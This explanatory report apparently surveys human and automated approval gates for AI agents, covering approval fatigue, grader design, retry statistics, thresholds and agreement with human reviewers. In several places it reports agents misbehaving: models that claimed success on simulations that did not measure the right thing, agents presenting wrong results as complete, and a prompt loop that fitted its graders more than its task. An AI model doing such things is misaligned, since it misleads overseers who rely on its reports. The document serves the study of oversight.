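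### Whether agents push people out of the loop

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that these causes reinforce one another, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". They reason that a person has to watch while the agent works, because nobody can test in advance everything an agent might do and a review of the final output misses some errors. That person is usually the user, who is also trying to get a job done and faces more plans, actions and explanations than anyone could read. The user therefore relies on shortcuts, and long use of AI reduces the expertise needed to supervise better.

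Developers may treat users' approvals as evidence that a system is doing well. If tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training on their approvals could unintentionally produce more proposals of that kind, which would make careful review even less likely.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine offers results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks a person to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. They partly agree with the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but point out that users are short of the attention needed to use an explanation. Others expect better-aligned systems to make oversight unnecessary, but Mitchell and colleagues reply that such systems do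 not yet exist, and that training on people's preferences relies on judgments from the same tired people.

The experiments best support the first part of this argument, since they show that people miss many faults within a single session. None of them followed the same reviewers for months to see whether their skill declined. Mitchell and colleagues base their case for lasting decline partly on studies of other activities, such as one of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Reviewing is also a skill, and someone who reviews plans every day might get better at it. The training loop remains a hypothesis, and the closest evidence for it is that people prefer and trust chatbots that flatter them.

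Poor review also affects who gets blamed. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) warns that companies often treat users as the safety mechanism without giving them the authority or resources to supervise an agent. Users may then be held responsible for failures that began elsewhere. A recorded approval makes it easier to blame them, even if the prompt gave them no real chance of seeing the fault.

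### Ways to keep reviewers attentive

Mitchell and colleagues collect more than 20 remedies, some for people who build agents and others for organisations that use them. Most come from research on other kinds of automation, and few have been tested directly at the gates of a design loop.

Several methods make the user think before approving. Users can record their own view before they see the agent's proposal, which keeps the proposal from anchoring their judgement. At an important gate, they can also answer a question such as "What assumption does your approval rest on?" The clinic example suggests that these methods catch different faults. A manager who first wrote "text patients at nine the day before" would probably think that "09:00 server time" matched. The question about assumptions is more likely to expose the problem, because one honest answer is "that the server's clock shows Denver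 time".

A forced pause can help, though the best evidence concerns deliberate manipulation, not ordinary mistakes. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, studied 303 people working with agents whose output an attacker had manipulated. Participants noticed something odd 8.6% of the time with a single warning at the start, 20% with a small reminder beside every response, and 25% with an alert that stopped the work until they acknowledged it. People with technical expertise did no better than others. The alert appeared only when output was suspicious, and users would probably click through one that appeared on every proposal.

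Better displays can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested 12 people to compare the ordinary display with one that combined the most promising features of earlier designs. Half the answers people checked were wrong. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the ordinary one, a difference of two answers out of 48.

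The published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, so the small gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct ones. They found errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. The new display put green ticks beside requirements the agent had marked as met, which may have reassured people when the agent was mistaken. Hossain and colleagues got more encouraging results with a display that described what an action would do and let users decide whether it was right.

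Organisations can measure how often reviewers catch faults by planting known ones among the real proposals. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to a missed fault with a break, a change of task or more training. Planting faults also makes them less rare, so reviewers have more reason to keep looking. Someone has to keep the planted faults out of the finished design. Anthropic's vendor did this by changing only the text that testers saw, but a false requirement in a plan would be harder to contain.

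The method also needs many review decisions. If a reviewer catches five of ten planted faults, the estimated catch rate is 50%, with a standard error of about 16 percentage points. A company whose staff review hundreds of changes a week can plant enough faults for a useful estimate, but a clinic manager who approves three documents cannot.

Other remedies change the conditions of work. Breaks and rotation should help if fatigue explains the decline over a session, and regular work without AI may preserve the skills that Bainbridge worried people would lose. If an agent finishes a logical unit of work before review, the user can judge related changes together. An organisation can also stop rewarding people for the volume they approve, or assign review to someone who does not benefit from quick approval. A person designing something alone has nobody to rotate with and usually wants the result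 soon, so only some of these remedies are available at an ordinary user gate.

Software can also check for signs of inattention, such as review times that shrink while proposals grow more complex. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may start trying to satisfy the measure, for instance by leaving a document open longer without reading it. They also cite early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. Users who find a gate tedious may switch it off, as many Claude Code users already had.

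## How an automated grader approves or rejects a proposal

An automated grader applies the same checks to every proposal, however many it has graded, so approval fatigue does not affect it. But it misses any fault that its checks don't cover, and it can reject good work for reasons unrelated to what the user needs.

### From proposal to verdict

Most grader gates follow the same steps. The loop collects the proposal and the evidence for it, such as a program's output. It usually runs fixed checks first because they are cheap. A language model then scores the proposal against a rubric of written criteria. The gate combines the scores, compares the result with a threshold, and either accepts the proposal or returns it with a critique. After a set number of failures, the loop stops. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) notes that a gate can save money by stopping at the first failed check without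 changing which proposals pass. A gate that does this mentions only one fault in each critique.

OpenAI's *Self-Evolving Agents*, a programming guide written with the consultancy Bain, contains a complete gate of this kind. Its agent summarises sections of a regulatory document about an injectable drug. The proposal is the agent's prompt, and the evidence is a summary the agent writes using that prompt. Four graders score each summary, and the last column gives the guide's sample scores for one.

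| Grader | What it scores | Pass mark | Sample score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical names | Share of listed names in the source that reappear exactly in the summary | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Length | Closeness to a target of 100 words | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Similarity | How close the summary is to the source, based on numerical representations of both texts | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Model judge | GPT-4.1's rating of how well the summary preserves the important facts | 0.85 | 0.80 |

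A summary passes if at least 75% of the graders pass it or if its average score is at least 0.85. If it fails, the gate turns the failed checks into a written critique. A second model uses the critique, the old prompt, the source and the summary to write a new prompt. The loop saves this prompt under a new version number and tries again, up to three times per section. An engineer can return to an earlier version if a later prompt does worse.

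When a third failure reaches the limit, the code writes one more prompt and uses it for the next section without testing it. The guide's overview describes a safer rule, which is to alert an engineer.

The same loop can run on human feedback. A person marks each summary as good or bad in a web tool and adds comments. The tool then writes a new prompt from this feedback. OpenAI suggests stopping once more than 80% of the summaries get positive feedback. It recommends human feedback for production and pilots, and a model judge for development, where speed matters more. One of OpenAI's sample comments is a request for bullet points, which none of the four graders measures.

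### A pass and a fail by hand

The four sample scores in the table add up to 3.01, an average of 0.75. Only the similarity score reaches its pass mark, so 25% of the graders pass the summary. The summary fails because both the average and the share of passing graders are too low. Another summary in the guide totals 3.66, an average of 0.915, which is high enough to pass regardless of how many individual graders pass it.

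However, the guide's printed output marks the first summary's length and model-judge scores as passes, even though both are below 0.85. With those two passes, three of the four graders pass the summary, and the gate approves it. The output may come from a version with lower thresholds. A gate's log should record the thresholds as well as the scores so that people can check its decisions later.

Because the two rules are combined with "or", a summary can also pass with a lower average than one that failed. In the sample run, a summary with an average of 0.805 failed, and a later summary of the same section passed with 0.762. The later one must have satisfied three graders, which is enough to pass however low the fourth score is. For example, scores of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.20 would pass even if the 0.20 was for preserving the facts. A gate can avoid this by rejecting any summary that fails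 an essential check.

The chemical-name score shows how literal a fixed check can be. Of the chemicals on the code's list, only "Water" and "P", the symbol for phosphorus, occur in the source section. The "P" matches the first letter of "Pyruvate", and the drug's name doesn't count because the list capitalises it differently. The summary contains a capital P but spells "water" with a small w, so it scores one out of two. A capital W would have raised the average to 0.88 and changed the fail to a pass. Instead, the summary would be criticised for leaving out chemical names.

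The run ended with version 5 of the prompt, which had passed on three sections but had never been run on the first two. Version 5 also forbids the agent to summarise, which suggests that the loop was fitting the prompt to the graders more than to the task.

### Graders that measure

Test suites, simulations and fixed rules measure properties of a proposal. A language model with a rubric can judge qualities that nobody has reduced to a formula, but its scores can change with the model or the wording of the rubric.

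*Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025) describes a system that designs new language model architectures and grades them with both models and a program. A model reviewer must rate an idea at least 4 out of 5 before other models turn it into code. Each piece of code must then pass a checking program, which tests whether it runs and can learn, and score at least 3 out of 5 from a model observer. If the code fails either check, the system restores the last accepted version and tries again.

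In a test with 100 ideas, 92% led to valid code. The share fell to 89% without the model observer and to 30% without the checking program. This comparison favours the program, because "valid" means the code passes the program's checks. The observer also assesses novelty and faithfulness to the idea, which these percentages don't measure.

The model reviewers' ratings were hard to use for passing or rejecting designs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and GPT-4o's ratings clustered tightly around 4.2, while o1-preview's averaged 3.64, so a pass mark of 4 was much stricter with o1-preview than with the other two. Among the designs that passed and went on to training, the ratings had almost no correlation with measured performance.

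A gate for engineering design can rely much more on measurement. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra redesign a magnesium stent, a tubular scaffold that holds a blood vessel open, to lower the strain in its bends. Each design went through a geometry check and then a two-hour simulation. The agent could run only 15 simulations, but the geometry checks didn't count toward that limit. A script compared the results with limits on the stent's width, shortening and volume of metal. The best design had 32% less strain than the original.

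The researchers fixed the objective and the limits before the run and closed several loopholes. A design that made the simulation fail still counted as one of the 15, so the agent gained nothing by submitting it. The limit on how much the stent may shorten as it expands was set in millimetres, because a longer stent could meet a percentage limit without any real improvement. The researchers also rebuilt a few designs almost unchanged to see how much the scores varied, and treated smaller differences as noise.

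A simulation can still mislead if it leaves out something important. Starostina and colleagues had an earlier design tested in a more detailed simulation that included crimping the stent onto its balloon. The design's strain was 14% lower than the original's in that simulation, compared with about 25% lower in the one used to approve or reject designs. In a separate test, language models had to set up a simulation themselves. The weakest models accepted set-ups that ran but didn't measure what they were supposed to, and reported success.

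Models that write their own tests often make them too narrow. In *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 19 models wrote programs meant to accept every valid solution to a task and reject the invalid ones. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. In the records the researchers analysed in detail, 88% to 96% of the false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to their task.

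In one banking task, the grading program allowed only a fixed list of actions. The list omitted a harmless lookup that the task permitted, so the program rejected all nine valid solutions. The agent that wrote the program had never checked that it would accept a valid solution. Running a known good proposal through a new grader would expose this kind of error, and running several different ones would expose more errors.

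Yin and colleagues took 267 tasks from existing benchmarks and discarded 45 because the original graders were defective. In 35 of those 45, the grader counted skipped tests as passes.

### Graders that judge

Language models can also be too strict. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on 114 pairs of chip designs written as code, with one correct and one faulty version in each pair. The models saw one version at a time, with its specification, and could not run it. Eleven of the 12 approved at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but the share of correct designs they rejected ranged from 2% to 59%. In some rejections, the models misapplied the rules of the coding language, and in others they relied on requirements that were not in the specification.

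Whether a model gives its verdict before or after its reasoning affects its accuracy. Mahmud's standard format put the verdict before the reason. In 15 cases, a model gave a verdict and then reached the opposite conclusion in its explanation. A gate that reads only the verdict would act on the wrong conclusion. When three models that usually answer briefly had to work through the design before giving a verdict, their accuracy rose by 11 to 16 percentage points. Telling them to do the same work after the verdict did not help.

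Taking a majority vote among five answers from the same model did not help either. All five votes agreed on 93% to 94% of the designs, so the model mostly repeated its mistakes.

Testing a grader with artificial faults may overstate how well it catches real ones. On 42 of the designs, the 12 models together missed 28 of 504 real faults made by code-writing models, but only 9 of 504 artificial faults made by changing a single operation. The artificial faults may have been easier to notice because the rest of the code was correct.

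A grader can correctly reject a design and still give a bad critique. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the faulty designs but explained the actual fault in only 41%. In a design loop, the agent receiving such a critique might change something that was already right.

### A loop with two conditions for stopping

An engineering design can meet every requirement and still be far from the best available. Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2026) studied this problem in *Supervising Ralph Wiggum* using a "Ralph Wiggum loop", in which an agent keeps trying until an external check passes its work. The loop is named after a character in *The Simpsons*.

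The agent, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, had to design a 400-volt battery pack from standard cylindrical cells. The pack had to hold at least 50 ampere-hours (Ah), supply 48 amperes without exceeding 60°C and fit in a 1000 × 1000 × 250 mm space. Within those limits, the agent aimed to maximize capacity. After each attempt, one program calculated the pack's size, temperature and electrical performance. A second program, the validator, checked that the cells did not overlap, that the wiring was possible and that the design met every limit.

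The agent had up to 30 attempts, and it could finish only when the validator had passed the design and the agent was confident that it could not meaningfully improve the design. The validator sets only a minimum, so it passes both a 50 Ah pack and a 190 Ah pack. How far a design exceeds that minimum depends on what the agent tries and when it stops.

Xu and colleagues ran three versions of the loop 30 times each. The plain loop averaged 72 Ah and failed to produce a valid design in one run. The second version, which averaged 106 Ah, gave the agent a summary of its progress and instructions to set goals, identify the main obstacle and consider alternatives. The third version, which averaged 141 Ah, added a supervising agent that used the same model, reviewed the progress and suggested a strategy for the next attempt. All three versions took about nine attempts per run, so the supervised loop's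 higher average did not come from trying more designs.

The supervisor seems to have steered the designs away from a poor way of preventing overheating. The plain loop tended to space the cells further apart, which uses up room, while the supervised loop tended to connect more cells in parallel, so that each carried less current. The heat a cell produces is *I*²*R*, where *I* is its current and *R* its resistance. If 20 cells share 48 amperes, each carries 2.4 amperes. With 56 cells, each carries about 0.86 amperes and produces roughly an eighth of the heat. The extra cells also raise the pack's capacity from 50 to 140 Ah.

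The supervisor could not approve or reject anything, so the study provides evidence for improving critiques but not for making approval rules stricter. It covers one design problem and one model. It measures effort by the number of designs tried, which leaves out the supervisor's own model calls.

### Self-review and review by another model

The simplest way to add a grader is to have the model review its own proposal. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) compared self-review with review by two other models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. Each reviewer then judged the same 100 solutions without seeing the correct answers. If a reviewer rejected a solution, Gemini received the critique and submitted one revision as its final answer.

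| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers put right | Correct answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 52% |
| Same model | 41 of 48 (85%) | 18 of 52 (35%) | 9 | 3 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b, from another family | 27 of 48 (56%) | 1 of 52 (2%) | 12 | 0 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model | 2 of 48 (4%) | 0 of 52 | 0 | 0 | 52% |

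Self-review caught the most wrong answers, but its gain of six percentage points was not statistically significant. The 12-point gain with gpt-oss-20b was significant (*p* = 0.0005). The two reviewers clearly differed in how many correct answers they rejected, but the difference in final accuracy between them could be due to chance, so the experiment does not establish that review by another model leads to more correct answers than self-review.

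In 15 of those 18 false rejections, Gemini returned the same correct answer despite the critique. In the other three, it changed a correct answer to a wrong one. One critique misused a theorem about circles, and Gemini changed the correct answer of 17 to 7. A model that followed critiques more readily might have lost more correct answers.

Rejecting a wrong answer often failed to fix it. Of the 27 wrong answers that gpt-oss-20b rejected, 12 became correct, 12 became different wrong answers and three stayed the same. The weak reviewer changed no answers but doubled the amount of text the models processed.

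The experiment was small and used only one model to solve the problems. To stay within a provider's limits, Tanveer showed reviewers only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, so they could not check the earlier steps of long ones. Also, 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews were unreadable and counted as acceptances. This can only have lowered its catch rate, but it may also have made its false-rejection rate look better. Because the experiment used only one model for each kind of reviewer, it cannot show how much of the benefit came from using a different model family and how much from using a model that was better at math.

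An automated gate needs a rule for missing verdicts, just as a user gate needs one for when nobody answers. OpenAI's code checks for results up to ten times, then uses whatever scores have arrived. In one of its sample logs, a summary passes just after this limit is reached.

Self-review may work better when the reviewer is trained separately and has more evidence. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes an OpenAI code reviewer that shares its underlying model with Codex, the company's coding agent. The reviewer was trained specifically to review code, and it can search the whole project and run code. Authors changed their code after 46% of its comments on changes written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% for human-written changes. Many of the comments were therefore useful, but these figures don't measure how many faults the reviewer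 missed.

### Trying again until something passes

If a loop keeps producing proposals until the grader accepts one, every faulty attempt is another chance for a false approval. The grader's approval rate, *s*, is calculated as before from the share of faulty attempts (*f*), the catch rate (*c*) and the share of sound attempts that the grader rejects (*r*).

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* shows that if the attempts are independent, the loop needs 1/*s* attempts on average, and the proposal it accepts is faulty with probability *f*(1 − *c*)/*s*.

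Suppose a grader catches 80% of faulty attempts and rejects 10% of sound ones. If half the attempts are faulty, the chance that an attempt passes, *s*, is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. The loop needs 1.8 attempts on average, and 18% of accepted proposals are faulty. On a harder task where 90% of attempts are faulty, *s* falls to 0.27. The loop needs 3.7 attempts on average, and 67% of accepted proposals are faulty, even though the grader's error rates are unchanged. Many retries are therefore a reason to distrust the proposal that finally passes. A good critique can improve the odds by making later attempts better than the first.

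Requiring two independent approvals on the harder task would cut the share of faulty proposals to 31%, but the loop would need 8.5 attempts on average. Two verdicts from the same model would probably help much less, since Mahmud found that repeated votes nearly always agree.

### Where to set the threshold

Raising the threshold usually catches more faults but also rejects more sound work. The numbers below are invented and assume a grader that scores 100 proposals, ten of them faulty. Precision is the share of rejected proposals that are faulty.

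| Threshold | Faulty proposals rejected | Sound proposals rejected | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 100% |
| 0.7 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 90 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 9 of 10 | 27 of 90 | 25% |

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) points out that changing the threshold selects a point on this trade-off but does not make the grader better. A gate that collects several votes involves the same choice. Rejecting a proposal if any vote is against it catches more faults, while rejecting it only if all votes are against it spares more sound work. For scientific discovery, the paper proposes limiting the rate of false rejections and then catching as many faults as possible within that limit. This makes sense when correct solutions are rare and rejecting one would be a serious loss.

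The same grader can also have very different error rates on different kinds of work. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) tested a final check on an agent's completed tasks. On retail tasks, the check rejected 61% of invalid results and 17% of correct ones, and the share of all tasks where the agent presented a wrong result as complete fell from 57% to 21%. On airline tasks, the check also rejected 61% of invalid results, but it rejected 7 of the 17 correct ones (41%). Seventeen results is a small sample, but the difference is a reason to test a threshold on the kind of work it will be used on.

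OpenAI favours precision over catch rate, or recall, in its code reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues argue that developers will bypass a slow or noisy reviewer, and then it protects nobody. They want each comment to be worth the developer's time, so they aim to maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose catching a real bug saves an hour later, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. If *p* is the chance that the comment is correct, its expected value in minutes is 60*p* − 5 − 10(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above 21%. If the bug would waste ten hours, the comment is worthwhile when *p* is above 2.5%. A comment on a typo that saves two minutes is not worth making even if it is correct. Precision therefore matters least for the faults that would waste the most time. OpenAI lets developers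 use written instructions to adjust the balance between precision and catching more faults.

A better reviewer can improve both precision and catch rate. When OpenAI gave GPT-5 access to the whole project and let it run code, it found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the changed lines.

OpenAI makes the opposite choice when it trains models to write code. Trębacz and colleagues prioritize catching mistakes in the automated checks used in training, and accept that the checks will be oversensitive. These checks can also use extra information about the task, whereas the deployed reviewer often has to guess what a developer intended.

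A grader inside a design loop sends its critiques to a model, so false alarms don't make developers trust it less, but they can still spoil correct work, as Tanveer's experiment shows. How strict the grader should be also depends on whether anyone checks the proposal later. OpenAI's reviewer can be allowed to miss some faults because developers are still supposed to check the code themselves. If nobody will look at a proposal again before the next stage builds on it, it may be reasonable to tolerate more false rejections in order to catch more faults.

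## How closely graders agree with the people they replace

One way to test a grader is to give it and a person the same finished proposals and count how often their verdicts match. Because the proposals are fixed, this test doesn't measure what happens when an AI system revises its work to get the grader's approval. The match rate also needs to be compared with the rate at which two people agree, since people often disagree about the same proposal.

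### Automated tests and maintainers

METR's study of code changes measured both kinds of disagreement. Four maintainers of three open-source projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written while trying to solve 95 problems in those projects. Of these changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR asked the maintainers to review as they normally would, but not to object if a change came without new tests.

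On average, the tests' pass rate was 34.9 percentage points higher than the share of changes that maintainers would merge. Some of that gap comes from the maintainers' inconsistency. They accepted 68% of the human changes that had already been merged, so METR divides each merge rate by 0.68 to correct for this.

METR's figures imply that about 57.6% of the agents' attempts passed the tests and that the maintainers would have merged about 22.7%, counting every change that failed the tests as rejected. Dividing 22.7% by 0.68 gives 33.4%, which is 24.2 points below the tests' pass rate.

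This adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI changes as often as good human ones. The 68% rests on only 47 decisions, so its 95% range is roughly 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap anywhere from 16 to 30 points. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes, or judged old changes by newer standards.

METR also tried a looser standard, under which a change succeeded if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human changes met it. The agents' scores under this standard were still only about half their test scores, so minor last-minute objections don't explain the whole gap.

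The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more code changes that passed without properly solving the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would once have failed the tests now fell short only on code quality, for example because the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models. Tests that run a program and check its output can't detect most code quality faults.

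The tests' pass rate also rose 9.6 points a year faster than the merge rate, but this difference is not significant at the 5% level. It shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, if the comparison includes only models that were the best available at release.

The agents METR tested had no chance to revise their work, and better instructions might have fixed many of the quality problems, so METR does not treat the gap as a limit on what agents can do. But newer models can also score well on benchmarks and disappoint the people who would use their work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Hong did not compare two verdicts on the same work, so the test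 can't show how large METR's gap would be today.

### Tests that reject good work

The tests in METR's study rarely rejected valid changes, but people had already screened that benchmark for overly strict tests. Other test suites can be much worse. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer and more realistic programming tasks, and estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken.

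An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI then had reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each task and judged 249 to be broken.

Some tests required details the task never mentioned. For example, a test might require a particular function name and reject a working program that used another. Other task descriptions left out requirements or pointed towards the wrong behaviour. Both faults cause false rejections. Tests that cover too little of the requested feature let incomplete work through. The engineers chose this as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review, so the automated audit may have under-reported lenient tests.

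The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that fails only 19.7% of all tasks must have passed some broken ones, amounting to at least 10% of the benchmark. Some of those passes may be incomplete work, and others may be lucky guesses at an unstated requirement.

OpenAI says many of the faults arose because developers wrote the tests to check one particular change, often after long discussions that the AI model never sees. A design loop could have the same problem if its tests come from a single reference solution. The tests would measure how closely a proposal resembles that solution, so a different design that works equally well might fail.

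### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) examines the choice between proposals for AI safety research. No program can check which proposal is better, whereas a test suite at least measures whether a program does something.

Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. That researcher's preference counts as the correct answer.

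To estimate how well people would do, Baig and colleagues compared these answers with scores from other researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the researcher who gave the answers. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so the team took one score for each, sometimes from different people, and checked which was higher. Excluding ties, the higher-scoring proposal was the one the original researcher preferred 77% of the time. Other ways of choosing which pairs to keep gave figures from 70% to 82%.

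The best model, Fable 5, matched the researchers' answers 60% of the time, and later models in the study, such as Opus 5 and Kimi K3, did no better. With 92 pairs, guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 was barely above chance and no other model was clearly better than guessing. The pairs also reuse the same 50 proposals, so they provide less information than 92 independent comparisons would.

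Some of the models' errors had little to do with research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to the question that had prompted a proposal. Under the rubric, which the researchers also used, graders were not supposed to focus on how well a proposal answered that question. But when both proposals answered the same question, the models' explanations relied on it 42% of the time. Hiding the question raised accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points, but there were only 18 of them, so the gain was about three pairs.

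More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that *TASTE* gave neither side enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 could not search the web. Both might do better with more time and resources, so the 17-point difference applies to quick judgements.

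The researchers often disagreed with each other too. Before discussion, their preferences matched only 53% of the time across all pairs of proposals on the same question. Baig and colleagues used transcripts of the discussions to find out why. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, which discussion can correct. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how widely a technique would work. In another 21%, they gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success. When two people disagree about how much novelty matters, a grader can't match both unless it is told whose verdict to predict.

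### Reviewing papers

Language models have agreed with people more often about finished papers, at least when the papers were clearly good or clearly bad. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) built a review system in which one model, DeepSeek-R1, plays three reviewers, the authors who reply to them and the chair who sums up. The system accepts papers with an average score of at least 6 out of 10.

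The researchers first tested the system on 100 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference that had accepted half of them. The system's decisions matched the conference's 73.7% of the time, and its scores had a correlation of 0.50 with those of the human reviewers. The rejected papers had official scores of 1 to 4 and the accepted ones 6 to 9, so the sample left out many borderline papers. Agreement would probably be lower on an ordinary mix of submissions.

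Li and colleagues then compared 100 human-written papers with papers that AI models had written on the same topics. The AI-written paper got the higher score in 66% of comparisons and the human-written one in 26%. Human readers showed no such preference. To save time, the researchers had the AI models predict experimental results instead of running the experiments, which a reviewer that sees only the text can't detect.

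The review system favoured the style of AI-written papers, which used more concise sentences and a more varied vocabulary. It also gave persistently low scores to some papers written by humans that discussed problems such as risk and fairness, although human readers considered those papers valuable. In a design loop, where an AI system writes every proposal, the preference for AI style could make a fixed pass mark too lenient, and the bias against discussing risk could penalise plans that openly state their risks.

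A high rate of agreement can also come from a grader that makes no distinctions. Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* describes a study by Gary King and Steven Worthington at Harvard. They had Claude Opus write a matching review for each of 134 human reviews of academic papers. An AI judge, GPT-5.5, preferred the AI review in every pair. Three former journal editors compared ten of the pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time. The judge therefore agreed with the editors 87% of the time on those pairs, but a rule that always chose the AI review without reading either one would have agreed with them just as often.

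Statisticians correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In the Harvard study, observed and expected agreement are both 87%, so kappa is 0. The AI reviews may well have been better, as the editors mostly thought, but the result can't show whether GPT-5.5 would recognise a bad one, which a grader at a gate has to do.

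Guessing would be right half the time in both the ICLR test and *TASTE*, so the ICLR system's 73.7% gives a kappa of 0.47. In *TASTE*, kappa is 0.20 for Fable 5 and 0.54 for people.

### Where graders do better

Grading is easier when the quality that matters is measurable. AI systems that struggle to pick the better research proposal from its text can do very well when they can see which ideas work in experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems and had them design experiments, see the results and design more. The best model, Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert to reach the same score, although the uncertainty is wide (the 95% range for its advantage is 1.15 to 4.37 times).

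In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) likewise used benchmarks to determine which training methods reduced failures such as deception in AI models. The AI agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers. These studies don't show that AI models have good judgement about which problems are worth working on, because people chose the problems and the measurements.

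However, measurement does not guarantee agreement with people. METR's tests measured behaviour accurately in many cases where the maintainers rejected the code for its style. A grader also needs criteria that cover what people care about. Agreement varied by criterion in a Carnegie Mellon study reported by Inc. Russia, a business news site. GPT-6 Astra judged 135 pieces of research that AI systems had produced on problems from scientists at US national laboratories. The scientists always agreed with its verdicts on the direction of the research, but only about two-thirds of the time with those on scientific quality.

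Writing down the criteria helps, though not always enough. Most models did better on *TASTE* when they saw the researchers' rubric, but they still broke its instruction about the prompting question. If people find their criteria hard to write down, a grader can try to learn them from past verdicts. When Baig and colleagues put examples of the researchers' preferences in the prompt, only some models improved. The models' explanations often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher seemed to like.

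Training on a much larger set of verdicts has worked better. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked scientists to rate research ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. The 6,749 scientists who responded gave 25,139 sets of ratings on qualities such as novelty and feasibility. Existing models agreed only weakly with these ratings, and giving the models relevant literature or telling them to answer as a scientist made little difference. But after further training on the ratings, a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, did up to 27% better than the leading models. It agreed with the scientists about as closely as human peer reviewers agree with each other.

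Agreement also depends on what is being judged. In *Watson & Holmes*, Leelawat and Griffin (2026) validated an automated grader against human assessors. The grader marks written answers to the puzzles in a detective game. A detective puzzle has a solution, so assessors have less room to disagree than researchers choosing between proposals.

### The limits of human agreement

When people disagree, even a perfect grader can't match all their verdicts. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each person independently picks it with probability *p*. Two people then agree with probability

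*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

If two people agree 77% of the time, *p* is about 0.87, so a grader that always picked the better proposal would match one person's answers 87% of the time. If they agree 53% of the time, as the safety researchers did before discussion, *p* is about 0.62, and the same grader would match only 62% of the answers. The grader would appear to do poorly, even though every mismatch would be the person's mistake.

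Under this simple model, a grader as good as one researcher would score 77% on *TASTE*, and a better grader could score higher. A score well above 87% would suggest that the grader had learned the researchers' personal tastes. This could well happen in *TASTE*, since one researcher supplied 38 of the 92 answers.

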